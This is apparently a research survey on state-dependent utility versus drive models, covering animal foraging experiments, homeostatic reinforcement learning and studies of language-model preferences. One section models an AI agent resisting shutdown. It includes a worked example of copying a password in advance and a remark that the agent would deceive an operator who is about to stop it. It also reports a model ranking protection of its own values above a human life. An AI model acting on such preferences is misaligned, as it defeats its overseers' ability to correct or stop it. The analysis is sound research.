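A theorist can rewrite any drive model as utility maximization. If a cue makes an agent grab food regardless of the consequences, the theorist can say that the agent places an enormous value on histories in which it grabs food after that cue. This is true, but it adds nothing to the description of the reflex.

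Shah's argument concerned the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, under which anyone with sufficiently consistent preferences over lotteries acts as if maximizing expected utility. He argues that this result is not very interesting if the outcomes are complete histories of the universe. It is more interesting if they are snapshots of the world at one time, but he sees no reason to assume that an AI system would care only about snapshots. People don't, since a traveler will pay to fly to Rome and back for a holiday even though she ends up where she started with less money. Richard Ngo examined the disagreement in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) and concluded that Shah was broadly right, though he thought the issue was more complicated than Shah had suggested. He later lost confidence in his definitions, but not in his overall conclusion.

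Several people replied to Shah. Ronny Fernandez, in *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepts that the argument is technically sound but thinks it leaves out an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace argues that pressure to be coherent still moves agents toward goal-directed behavior, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. This is a claim about how agents change, so it could be true even though coherence itself doesn't rule out any behavior.

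Another reply is that a policy that did something arbitrary after every possible history would need a lookup table larger than the physical universe, so nobody can build such an agent. This excludes most of the behaviors that make Shah's construction look absurd, but it doesn't exclude simple reflexes, and "eat whenever food is in sight" is much simpler to build than a planner.

A further reply is that researchers can often find out what a system would do in situations other than the one it was in. Shah has agreed that the claim of utility maximization has content when one knows this full range of behavior, although he still thinks that coherence alone doesn't establish that AI is dangerous. The reply depends on keeping the outcomes the same from one situation to the next. Tarsney's definition of an expected-utility maximizer, for example, requires one function over final outcomes to fit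 every decision tree. This requirement is demanding if the outcomes are amounts of money, but it has no force if each outcome includes the whole path through the tree, because every new tree then brings new outcomes.

### Making the model rule something out

Describing outcomes more finely made sense of the shopper who wants chips at six and an apple after dinner, but fine enough descriptions can make sense of any behavior. A useful way to judge how finely to describe outcomes is by a model's predictive content, which is the set of possible behaviors it rules out.

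Suppose someone chooses one item from each of the four menus that contain at least two of apples, chips and nuts, once when hungry and once when fed. There are 24 × 24 = 576 possible patterns of choices, and the table shows how many of them different models allow.

| Assumption | Patterns allowed |
| --- | --- |
| One ranking, whatever her hunger | 6 |
| One ranking for each measured state, and hunger can only move chips up | 12 |
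| One ranking for each measured state | 36 |
| Two rankings, and a hidden state that can change at every choice | 576 |

Measuring the state makes the biggest difference, reducing the number from 576 to 36. The measure has to be independent of the choices. Hours since the last meal works, unless the theorist then decides that a woman who chose chips an hour after lunch must have been hungry. Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting the state themselves, as they do when they withhold food from animals. But someone who has missed lunch for an experiment may be irritable as well as hungry.

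A theory of how the state affects preferences also narrows the possibilities. If hunger can raise the value of chips but not lower it, and can't reverse a preference between apples and nuts, only 12 of the 36 patterns remain.

When a state summarizes a long past, the theorist has to decide how much of that past to include. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the smallest adequate summary from the agent's preferences instead of choosing it in advance. Two histories belong to the same state if they end in the same physical situation, the agent is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows, and they remain equivalent after any further step is added to both. Under additional assumptions, no smaller summary can support the same step-by-step evaluation of plans.

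Becker and Murphy's model of smoking implies that two people with the same stock of past smoking, if otherwise alike, will behave identically from then on. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the stock fades each day, someone who has long smoked ten cigarettes a day has a stock of 50. So does someone who had never smoked before, and then smoked 40 cigarettes one day and 18 the next, since 0.8 × 40 + 18 = 50. It seems unlikely that these two would behave identically, and if they don't, the state has to include more than the stock.

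Haskell's method needs information that choices don't fully supply. It starts from preferences between whole lives, such as between the same future after a traumatic past and after a happy one, but nobody can choose their past. These comparisons resemble the ones that Karni and Schmeidler ask of Mr. Smith. Haskell can also split the remembered part of the state into a part that affects beliefs and a part that affects tastes, but only under further conditions, and some of the paper's models don't allow the split.

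A theorist can also require the same u(c, s) to fit different tasks. Suppose a hungry woman will take a bag of chips over $3 but not over $4. If she is equally hungry tomorrow, she should walk five minutes for the chips if she would do so for $3, and refuse if she would refuse to do so for $4. The same value for chips when hungry should explain both what she eats and her choice of menu, such as what she packs in the morning. A theorist who has to fit a new utility function for each task is treating the task as another hidden state.

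People are inconsistent enough that any model strict enough to be useful will sometimes fail, so it makes sense to score models by how well they predict. One such measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, uses predictions for each utility function in a given class that make better options more likely but are otherwise as uncertain as possible. An agent's score depends on how much the best of these predictions improves on assuming that the agent chooses at random.

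Suppose a shopper chooses between chips and an apple 100 times, half of them when hungry. She takes the chips 90 percent of the time when hungry and 10 percent of the time when fed. A utility function that ignores hunger can at best predict a 50 percent chance of chips every time, the same as guessing. One that includes hunger can predict the correct probability in each state. Its prediction gains log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits over guessing when she makes the likely choice and loses 2.32 bits when she makes the unlikely one. The average gain is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53 bits per choice, or about 53 bits in all.

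A utility function over her whole history could do better still, by assigning a value of 1 to exactly the 100 choices she made. It would gain 100 bits. But recording which of two options she took on 100 occasions also takes 100 bits, so the net gain is zero, and the function does not predict her next choice. The function that includes hunger needs only a few numbers. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness does not itself penalize long descriptions, so its result depends on which utility functions a researcher allows. If these include every function over histories, any agent that acts predictably can get a perfect score.

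A drive model in which hunger triggers chip-eating nine times in ten would also gain 53 bits on these choices. To tell it apart from the utility model, a researcher needs choices for which the two models make different predictions, such as what the shopper does when the price of chips doubles after she is already hungry.

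## Hunger as a measured state in animals and simulated agents

An experimenter can make a starling hungry by withholding food, and a programmer can read a simulated agent's energy level at every step. Because they know the state, they can test whether a utility description of hunger is wrong.

### Drive as distance from a set point

In the 1940s and 1950s, the leading psychological theory of motivation was Clark Hull's, in which animals learn to repeat whatever reduces a drive. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into an exact translation between drives and utility. In their model the body has a set point, such as an ideal level of glucose, and the drive D(H) is the distance between its present level H and the set point. The word here means the size of a need, which determines how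 strong the tendency to satisfy it will be. An outcome K moves the level from H to H + K, and its reward, as for Dulberg and colleagues' single-reward agent, is the resulting fall in the drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose the set point is 10 and the drive is the squared distance from it. Two units of food are then worth 16 − 4 = 12 to an animal at level 6 and only 4 to one at level 8. At level 10 they are worth −4, because they take the animal past its set point. The animal's level, H, is the state s in u(c, s).

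With several needs, the drive is

D(H) = (Σ_i |h_i* − h_i|^n)^(1/m)

where h_i is the level of one bodily variable, h_i* is its set point, and n and m are constants. If n > m > 1, each need lowers the value of satisfying the others. Take n = 4 and m = 2, which gives the squared distance when there is only one need. An animal four units short of food, with no other need, values two units of food at 12. If it is also four units short of water, the food lowers its drive only from 22.6 to 16.5, and is worth about 6.1. A drive model needs an arbitration rule to settle the competition between hunger and thirst, whereas here the competition follows from the shape of one function.

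### Why seeking reward keeps the body stable

Let D_t be the drive after t steps and γ the discount factor for each step. An animal that reaches its set point after w steps collects a discounted reward of

R = (D_0 − D_1) + γ(D_1 − D_2) + γ²(D_2 − D_3) + … + γ^(w−1)(D_(w−1) − D_w)

Every drive between the first and the last appears twice. The first bracket subtracts D_1 and the second adds back γD_1, which leaves −(1 − γ)D_1. In the same way, D_2 leaves −γ(1 − γ)D_2. The last drive, D_w, is zero. Therefore

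R = D_0 − (1 − γ)(D_1 + γD_2 + γ²D_3 + …)

The long bracket is the animal's total discounted deviation from its set point. The animal can't change D_0, and 1 − γ is positive, so the plan that earns the most reward also has the least deviation. The table shows three plans for an animal at level 6, with γ = 0.9.

| Plan | Levels | Discounted deviation | Discounted reward | Reward without discounting |
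| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eat two units, then two more | 6, 8, 10 | 4 | 15.6 | 16 |
| Wait a step, then do the same | 6, 6, 8, 10 | 19.6 | 14.04 | 16 |
| Starve to level 1, then eat nine units | 6, 1, 10 | 81 | 7.9 | 16 |

Without discounting, total reward depends only on the animal's starting and ending states, so the animal would be indifferent between eating at once and nearly starving first. Keramati and Gutkin take this as a reason why animals discount the future, but the indifference comes from defining reward as a change in drive. An animal that minimized its total deviation from the setpoint over time would prefer to eat at once, even without discounting.

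The equivalence also requires that plans end at the set point and that the discount factor be constant. A plan that stops short of the set point loses a further γ^w D_w of reward, though this loss shrinks as the plan gets longer. Under hyperbolic discounting, the terms no longer cancel in the same proportion at every step. Maximizing reward then minimizes a sum of deviations with different weights, so the two goals can favor different plans, although Keramati and Gutkin write that their results hold for hyperbolic discounting.

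Finally, the animal has to judge correctly how food and water will affect its body. In a 1969 experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that gave them water to drink, but not one that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate the effect of food or water from its taste, and that they seek saccharin because its taste misleads them.

One model of overeating gives tasty food a reward bonus T that doesn't depend on need. If need is measured as the squared distance from the set point, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the amount of food. For example, if two units of food carry a bonus of 4, an animal with a set point of 10 behaves as if its set point were 11, or as if it had underestimated its own energy level by 1. So even an experimenter who has measured the animal's energy can't tell from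 its eating whether it likes the taste, has a higher set point or feels hungrier than it is.

The model explains preparation better than Hull's does. When experimenters gave rats a distinctive cue before each daily injection of ethanol, the injections at first lowered the rats' body temperature, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A drive that responds only to a present shortfall can't produce this, but Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do it because warming up early reduced its later deviation. The rats resemble the shopper who packs a sandwich after breakfast, except that warming up is a bodily reflex. An animal that presses a lever for warmth when it sees a cue for cold would be a closer parallel, and Keramati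 and Gutkin predict that animals can learn this.

### Starlings and inferior options

Several experiments in the 1990s and 2000s seemed to show that animals choose irrationally. Adding an inferior option, or decoy, changed their preference between two better ones, which should not happen if each option has a fixed value. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, suspected that the decoys had changed how well fed the animals were. Animals, unlike people, can't be told about the options and have to learn about them by eating from them, and some decoys provide much more food than others.

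Their starlings pecked colored keys for food. The last column of the table includes the 60-second pause after each feeding.

| Option | Units of food | Delay | Units per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large reward | 5 | 10 s | 4.3 |
| Quick reward | 2 | 4 s | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 s | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.9 |

In one experiment, ten birds chose between a large reward and a quick one, with no decoy. The researchers gave them free food to mimic what they would have eaten from one decoy or the other. The birds preferred the large reward overall, and more strongly when they got less free food (p < 0.01).

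Another twelve birds trained with real decoys. Six ate only what they earned, and their preference for the large reward again tended to be stronger with the small decoy, which left them less well fed (p = 0.06). The other six received extra food to make up the difference, and the choice of decoy had no detectable effect on their preference (p = 0.68).

The birds without extra food also appeared to break a basic rule of rational choice, that adding an option can't increase the share of choices going to an existing one. They chose the quick reward more often from three options than from two, but this comparison was between choices made under different feeding conditions. When the birds were equally well fed in both cases, adding the third option made no significant difference.

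With six birds in a group, a real effect of the decoys could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiment without decoys is more convincing because, in it, food alone shifted the birds' preferences. In a later thesis, Barnett (2007) also examined how energy reserves affect starlings' foraging choices and found no violations of rationality.

The squared-distance model may explain why hunger strengthens a preference for the large reward. To a bird eight units short of its set point, five units of food are worth 64 − 9 = 55 and two units are worth 64 − 36 = 28, a difference of 27. To a bird six units short, the difference is only 15. A bird that always maximized value would choose the larger amount in both conditions, so the explanation must also assume that birds choose the worse option more often when the difference in value is smaller, as Schuck-Paim and colleagues propose.

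The hungrier starlings leaned toward the larger, slower reward, which is hard to reconcile with Loewenstein's account, in which hunger makes a small immediate meal more tempting than a larger delayed one. However, the starlings were making many choices in a row, so each bird also had to consider how fast it was gaining food overall. Schuck-Paim and colleagues note that other animal studies found more impulsive choices under hunger, and concede that the direction is hard to predict. Hunger explains little if it can account for a shift in either direction. Schuck-Paim and colleagues avoided this problem by using the experiment without decoys to predict which way preferences would move in the experiment with decoys.

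### Values learned while hungry

Other experiments on starlings found an effect that current hunger can't explain. Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik (2004), in *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings*, trained twelve birds to peck two keys of different colors in separate sessions. The birds were hungry during sessions with one key and had already eaten before sessions with the other. Both keys gave identical food. When the birds could choose between the keys, they preferred the one they had used while hungrier.

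Pompilio and Kacelnik (2005), in *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, measured how long the delay to food could be on the "hungry" key, which the birds had met while hungry, before they stopped preferring it. The other key always delivered food after 10 seconds. The birds strongly preferred the hungry key when its delay was the same, and became indifferent only when its delay reached 17.5 seconds. Having met a key while hungry therefore offset about 7.5 seconds of extra waiting. Other evidence showed that the birds knew both delays, so they had not simply confused them.

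*State-dependent learned valuation drives choice in an invertebrate* (Pompilio, Kacelnik and Behmer, 2006) reports the same behavior in locusts. According to *Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006), a news report on the study, locusts that encountered peppermint-flavored grass when hungry and lemon-flavored grass when less hungry later preferred peppermint. The preference reversed when the researchers swapped the flavors, so a liking for mint doesn't explain it.

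The function u(c, s) fails here because it values food only by the bird's hunger at the time of the choice. Suppose a starling has used a red key at level 6 and a green key at level 8, and each key gives two units of food. In the earlier example, that food is worth 12 at level 6 and 4 at level 8. But the bird is at a single level when it chooses between the keys, so the food from both has the same value. Any function of the food and the bird's present hunger therefore makes it indifferent. With a delay of 15 seconds for the red key and 10 for the green one, a bird that dislikes waiting should prefer green, but the starlings still leaned toward the key they had used when hungrier.

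Adding a remembered value for each key solves the problem. Each time the bird feeds from key k, it updates that value by

V_k ← V_k + η(r − V_k)

where r is the reward it has just felt and η is how fast it learns. After enough feedings, V is about 12 for red and 4 for green, and the bird picks red whatever its present hunger. This is also the pattern in the data. Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022), in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, review experiments on starlings, pigeons, fish and grasshoppers in which hunger or effort during learning affected preferences. In these experiments, the animals' state when they chose had no effect on how strong the preference was. In monkeys, too, preferences between foods appeared stable across levels of hunger.

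The bird could instead keep a separate value for each key at each level of hunger, as Keramati and Gutkin's agent does. But it has used the red key only while hungry and the green key only while fed. Unless it generalized from one level of hunger to the other, it would choose red when hungry and green when fed. Real starlings chose the key they had used while hungry in both conditions.

Experiments can refute the amended theory because the experimenter controls the training that sets remembered values, whereas a theorist can assign a hidden mood after seeing the choice. But the bird no longer maximizes the value of the food it is about to get. It values a food more if it was hungry when it learned about it, and will wait longer for it than for the same food learned about when less hungry. Kacelnik and colleagues think the mechanism usually serves animals well in nature, where hunger tends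 to go with conditions in which food matters more.

Remembered value also depends on more than hunger. Kacelnik and colleagues describe starlings that learned about two keys, each with a 10-second delay. One had appeared in sessions with a 5-second key, and the other in sessions with a 20-second key. The birds preferred the second, which had been the better option in its sessions, but were indifferent when its delay was 14 seconds instead of 10. A remembered fall in drive would not produce this preference on its own, so the extra variable must also depend on the alternatives.

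In the decoy experiments, starlings that trained with the small decoy were hungrier both when they chose and when they learned what the large and quick rewards were worth. Present hunger could explain their stronger preference for the large reward, but so could remembered values of 55 and 28 instead of 35 and 20. One detail favors present hunger, because among birds without extra food, the preference for the large reward grew faster over a session with the small decoy than with the slow one, as the gap in how much they had eaten widened.

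### An agent that resets its own priorities

Computer models allow a more direct test because researchers can inspect how the agent values its options. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* gives simulated agents a reward based on bodily needs, in the tradition of Keramati and Gutkin. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead lets an agent learn when to prioritize energy.

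The simulated agent is on a grid of nine squares with one fruit tree and one box of batteries. It starts with 6 units of energy and uses one for every action. A fruit gives it 5 points of achievement but no energy, and a battery refills its energy. The game ends if the agent runs out of energy or asks for help.

One of the agent's two parts is an inner controller, which the researchers trained beforehand to act under any weighting of achievement and energy and then froze. At each step, the controller picks the action with the highest weighted value. Changing the weights can therefore send the agent to the batteries instead of the tree, just as extra weight on taste made the hungry person switch from an apple to chips.

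The outer network sets the weights based on the present situation, including the agent's energy and the number of batteries left, but has no memory. Its only reward is 1 point for each step the agent survives, and Liu and colleagues did not program it to favor energy when energy is low. Across 200,000 games, they compared it with other ways of setting the weights.

| How the agent sets its priorities | Steps survived | Fruits collected |
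| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned outer network | 14.97 | 1.37 |
| Best fixed weights (0.5 each) | 12.88 | 1.75 |
| Rule: favor energy when it is at 3 or below | 11.81 | 1.47 |
| Rule: energy only, until the batteries are gone | 14.53 | 1.24 |
| No weights, trained directly to survive | 16.00 | 0.09 |

The rule most like an ordinary hunger drive, which favors energy when energy is low, did worse than the best fixed weights. The rule based on whether any batteries remained did nearly as well as the learned network, falling short by 0.44 steps. With so many games, that gap is not chance, although training the network again might change it.

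The learned weights reflected opportunities as well as need. In 93 percent of the situations where the network put almost all the weight on achievement, no batteries were left. Fruit doesn't help the agent survive, but weighting it heavily probably helped by keeping the game going. An inner controller with most of its weight on energy tends to ask for help once the batteries are gone, which ends the game, whereas one with most of its weight on fruit has an incentive to continue. In a larger version with a danger zone and a third weight for safety, the network again switched between priorities, and the agent survived 14.81 steps, compared with 16.26 for one trained directly to survive.

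Liu and colleagues call the learned weights "emotional preferences", but they don't claim that the agent feels anything. State-dependent preference describes its behavior better than drive does, because the agent compares its options on a single weighted scale at every step. The agent can also weight energy heavily when it isn't running low. In the game that Liu and colleagues show in detail, it started with its full 6 units and still put nearly all the weight on energy for about five steps, until it was about to collect a battery.

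These preferences are not a stable u(c, s), however, because the inner controller values each action as if the present weights would last for the rest of the game. The hungry shopper makes much the same mistake when she plans the week by her hungry tastes. Training partly makes up for this, since the outer network learned weights that led to longer games. But the outer network can only choose among behaviors the inner controller already has, which is why the agent trained directly to survive lasts about a step longer.

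The difference between a preference and a drive also becomes small when one weight is close to zero. If achievement has a weight of 0.01, the agent will take an action that is worse for energy by 1 only if it is better for achievement by 99, and nothing on the grid is worth that much. More than half the situations the agent met were closest to this extreme, with nearly all the weight on energy. In those situations, an observer who could add a few fruits to the tree but couldn't read the weights would see the agent go for the batteries despite the added fruit, as a drive model predicts.

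## Context-dependent choices in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through software, for example by searching an online shop and placing an order. It has no energy level like the grid agent's, which researchers could read at every step, so researchers looking for state-dependent preferences usually vary its context. The context is all the text the model has received so far, including instructions, earlier messages and the results of its actions.

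The best-known claim that trained agents have drives tied to context is shard theory, which the AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research center where Turner was then a postdoc, describes human values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, formed by past rewards. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then have more influence in similar situations. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope discussed whether superhuman AI systems will be coherent utility optimizers or a mixture of desires that different contexts activate.

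A shard is close to a drive, but shard theory was introduced without a mathematical description of how active shards determine an action. If their influences add up to a score for each action and the agent takes the highest-scoring one, the agent is maximizing a state-dependent utility function at that moment. If one active shard determines the action alone, it overrides the others.

### Shutdown avoidance as a preference

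Suppose an agent works normally until its context mentions a plan to shut it down, and then tries to block the shutdown. A drive theorist would say that the mention of a threat activates a drive to keep running. A state-dependent utility function u(c, s) can describe the same behavior, where the outcome c is whether the agent finishes its task and whether it is still running afterward, and the state s is whether the context mentions a threat.

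Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 6 in either context, and values still running at an extra 20 only if the context mentions a threat. To block a shutdown, it has to abandon the task, and the attempt succeeds half the time. Under threat, trying to block the shutdown is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10, which is more than 6, so the agent resists. If the task were worth 12, the agent would finish it and allow the shutdown. An agent with an override would resist however much the task was worth.

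Now suppose that before any threat appears, the agent could give up 1 unit of value to copy a password that would make a later attempt to resist certain to succeed. Having the password would raise the value of resisting from 10 to 20. If the chance of a threat is one in five, the password is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is more than the 1 given up, so an agent with foresight copies it. An agent without foresight judges the future by its present values, under which running is worth nothing extra, so it doesn't copy the password even if it knows that a threat is likely.

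| Model of the agent | Raising the cost of resistance | Preparing before any threat | Seeking or avoiding threats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Override | No effect once a threat appears | No | Neither, unless a separate planner foresees the override |
| State-dependent utility without foresight | Stops resistance if the cost is high enough | No | Neither |
| State-dependent utility with foresight | Stops resistance if the cost is high enough | Yes, if the expected benefit exceeds the cost | Avoids threats if they lower the utility it can expect, and seeks them if they raise it |

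The agent's behavior under threat isn't enough to fill in the last column. In the example, a threat adds 20 to the value of running. Suppose it instead subtracts 20 from the value of being shut down. Resisting is then worth −10 and finishing the task −14, so the agent still resists, by the same margin of 4. But in the first version the agent can expect 10 under threat and only 6 otherwise, so with foresight it would seek out threats. In the second it can expect −10 under threat and would give up some value to avoid threats.

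A shutdown threat also gives an agent new information. An agent that wanted to keep running in every context would have no reason to resist until it learned that someone planned to shut it down. Its behavior would then look like a triggered drive, even though its preferences never changed. To distinguish a triggered drive from a constant preference, an experimenter needs a cue that doesn't change the agent's chance of being shut down, such as a news story about an unrelated system that its owners switched off.

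### Which steps toward power need foresight

Some steps in the argument that AI systems will seek power and resources don't require planning across contexts. An agent has reason to acquire whatever immediately helps with its current goal. Under threat, the agent in the example would take the password if it could do so quickly enough. It would also have reason to deceive an operator who was about to stop it, since that would also serve its current goal.

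To gather resources before a goal becomes active, keep them after a threat has passed, or resist retraining, an agent must give weight in one context to what it will value in another. An agent without foresight that prefers to keep running only when it is under threat has no reason to protect that preference when there is no threat.

Without this kind of foresight, an agent could still accumulate a lot of resources. If it wants computing power for programming in one context and for research in another, it will acquire computing power in both without planning in one for the other. A single context can also last a long time, so an agent that spends a week on one task can prepare for the end of the week without planning beyond that context.

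### One utility function for each model

The main evidence that language models have stable preferences comes from asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) examines whether models have a coherent system of values or merely repeat opinions. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026), Mazeika and colleagues collected choices from 23 models over 500 outcomes described in text and fitted a utility function to each model.

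Their statistical model treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 2, y has a mean of 1, and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model should choose x about 92 percent of the time. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied the method to 144 scenarios by asking about all 10,296 pairs ten times each and adjusting μ and σ until the predicted shares came close to the observed ones.

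Mazeika and colleagues found that a single utility function fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The fit held when they translated the questions into seven languages, reworded them, or put unrelated text before them. They also used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates, for instance between lives in different countries. They treated the remaining inconsistency as random noise.

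Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that last assumption. They gave seven models every pair from four sets of 50 items and asked which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city was larger, or which isotope had the longer half-life. If a model has one ranking plus independent noise, and it picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent, it should pick A over C at least 70 percent of the time.

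The models broke this condition more often than noise could explain in nearly every combination of model and task, and they still did so when the wording and the order of the options stayed fixed. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

A model that switches between several consistent rankings can produce such cycles. Suppose it uses three rankings equally often: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. It will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two times out of three. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of up to five rankings and tested them on pairs left out of the fitting. The mixtures usually predicted those pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

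These rankings act as hidden moods, which can explain almost any choice if a theorist may add them freely. But using only five rankings for 50 items limits what the mixture can explain, and predicting choices between new pairs tests it. A harder problem is that differences between rankings can reflect confusion about facts rather than conflicting values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 cities by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The results for jokes and moral dilemmas may involve some confusion as well. The mixture also draws a ranking at random for each question, whereas shard theory needs a feature of the context to determine which ranking applies.

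### Token scores as utilities

With some models, researchers can look behind the choice. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible token i a score u_i, called a logit, and then picks token i with probability

exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ)

where τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is exactly the formula economists use for a person who maximizes utility plus a random error. If a model has to answer A or B in one token, the gap between the two logits can serve as a measured difference in utility.

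The match is a fact about the formula and would hold for a model that had learned nothing. Whether the logits behave like utilities is a separate question, which Buchanan and Foster tested by having 12 models choose between investments. Each investment had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percentage points, and they fitted the function

V = μ − βR, with R = σ² + μ²

in which a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. Every model was averse to risk, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. That range is wide enough to matter. Take a safe investment with a return of 6 and a standard deviation of 10, and a risky one with 12 and 30. At β = 0.003 their values are 5.6 and 8.9, so the risky one is better. At β = 0.011 they are 4.5 and 0.5, and the safe one is better.

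The models did well on tests of economic content. They always favored an investment that had both a higher return and a lower risk, and their choices between pairs rarely formed cycles. They did badly when irrelevant details changed. When offered two identical investments, most models strongly favored one position on the list. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than both others changed the odds between the original two. On an index where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.122 and 0.920. The lowest score corresponds to a shift in the odds by a factor of about 15.

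Inferior options also changed the preferences of starlings, but they did so because different decoys left the birds more or less hungry. Buchanan and Foster asked each question in a fresh session, so no such state could build up in the models, and the extra option had its effect simply by being in the context. It mostly changed how strongly a model preferred one investment, while the order of preference was more stable, so the effect should matter most when two options are close.

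Buchanan and Foster also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to have a chosen attitude to risk. They aimed for a β of 0.0045 and measured 0.00456 on investments not used in training. Developers can therefore install a utility function that holds for new choices, at least when the choices have the same format as the training examples and the model answers without deliberating.

### Refitting utilities in each context

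Trhlik and colleagues varied the context in which models chose between outcomes. They used 50 outcomes in the style of Mazeika and colleagues, covering human lives, money, animals, world events, the power of AI systems, and the model's own fate, including whether it could stop its shutdown. Five models chose between every pair in five settings. In one setting the model saw only the question, and in the other four it had to choose in order to complete a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script it was writing. Each model made 122,500 choices, and the researchers fitted a separate utility function for each setting. This is state-dependent utility with a measured state, since the experimenter decides which setting the model is in.

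The broad ranking of outcomes changed little between settings. Rankings from two settings had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical order. Much of that agreement comes from easy comparisons, such as between saving a life and owing money. But 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For outcomes about human lives, the correlation between a model's two most different settings averaged 0.71.

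When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI system's own values above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script, and in none in the other three settings. An evaluator who used only the bare question would have missed this ranking.

Exchange rates changed more across settings than ranks did. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of that gap is statistical noise, because five estimates would differ even if the setting had no effect, but noise can't explain the whole pattern of changes. In a companion experiment, models compared countries on traits such as culture and life expectancy. Changing the setting produced significant differences in 37 percent of tests on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 10 percent for rewording the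 question and 5 percent for changing the temperature.

It is less clear that the models' preferences changed. A model writing a Reddit post may make the choices it expects from someone writing such a post, much as a novelist can write a character's opinions without sharing them. Trhlik and colleagues say that their experiment can't distinguish a change in the model's values from a change in its guess about what the user expects. The difference hardly matters for predicting what the model will write, but it matters if the model later acts on its own, because a fixed preference for pleasing users would then produce different behavior from values that switch with the setting.

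The same ambiguity affects a study of shopping. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that models were on average more than twice as likely to choose a premium product after cues about pleasure as after cues about usefulness. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, raising the rate by 248 percent, but that description also gives the model information about what the shopper wants. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account, which indicates much less about what the shopper wants, had the smallest effect, an increase of 36 percent. Much of the apparent change in the model's preferences may therefore be the model responding to what the customer wants.

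### Predicting behavior in a new setting

A utility function fitted in one context predicts a model's choices in another fairly well if the model faces the same kind of question in both. It does much worse when the behavior takes a new form.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models over outcomes such as saving people of a given nationality or adopting a given policy. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers promised that if a piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in one condition and low in the other. A panel of other models compared pieces from the two conditions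 without knowing which was which.

The work for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons, which is no better than chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Larger differences in utility didn't produce an advantage either. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize.

Zhou and Ackerman ruled out the objection that the models were already doing their best by adding a plea for a strong effort to the prompt. The work with the plea won 76.8 percent of the time. Both versions of the prompt offered money for a children's hospital, so without the plea the models held back effort even for a good cause. A better objection is that the models may not believe the sponsor's offer. Choices in a competition depend on the probability that good work brings about the outcome as well as on the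 outcome's utility, and the experiment measured only the utility. The models did respond to part of the story, since their work got worse when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, but training against harmful requests could cause that without any weighing of consequences.

How well models' preferences predict their behavior depends on the behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Giving advice is much closer to stating a preference than writing a good translation is.

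A failed prediction could also mean that the agent has the same preferences but plans badly. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated both at once. Three models played three games with a scripted partner, in which they could contribute to a common fund, pay to prevent a shared loss, or draw on a resource that might run out. Leaving out a constant scale, the fitted utility of an outcome is

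U = θ_m[(1 − θ_a)X + θ_aY] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env E

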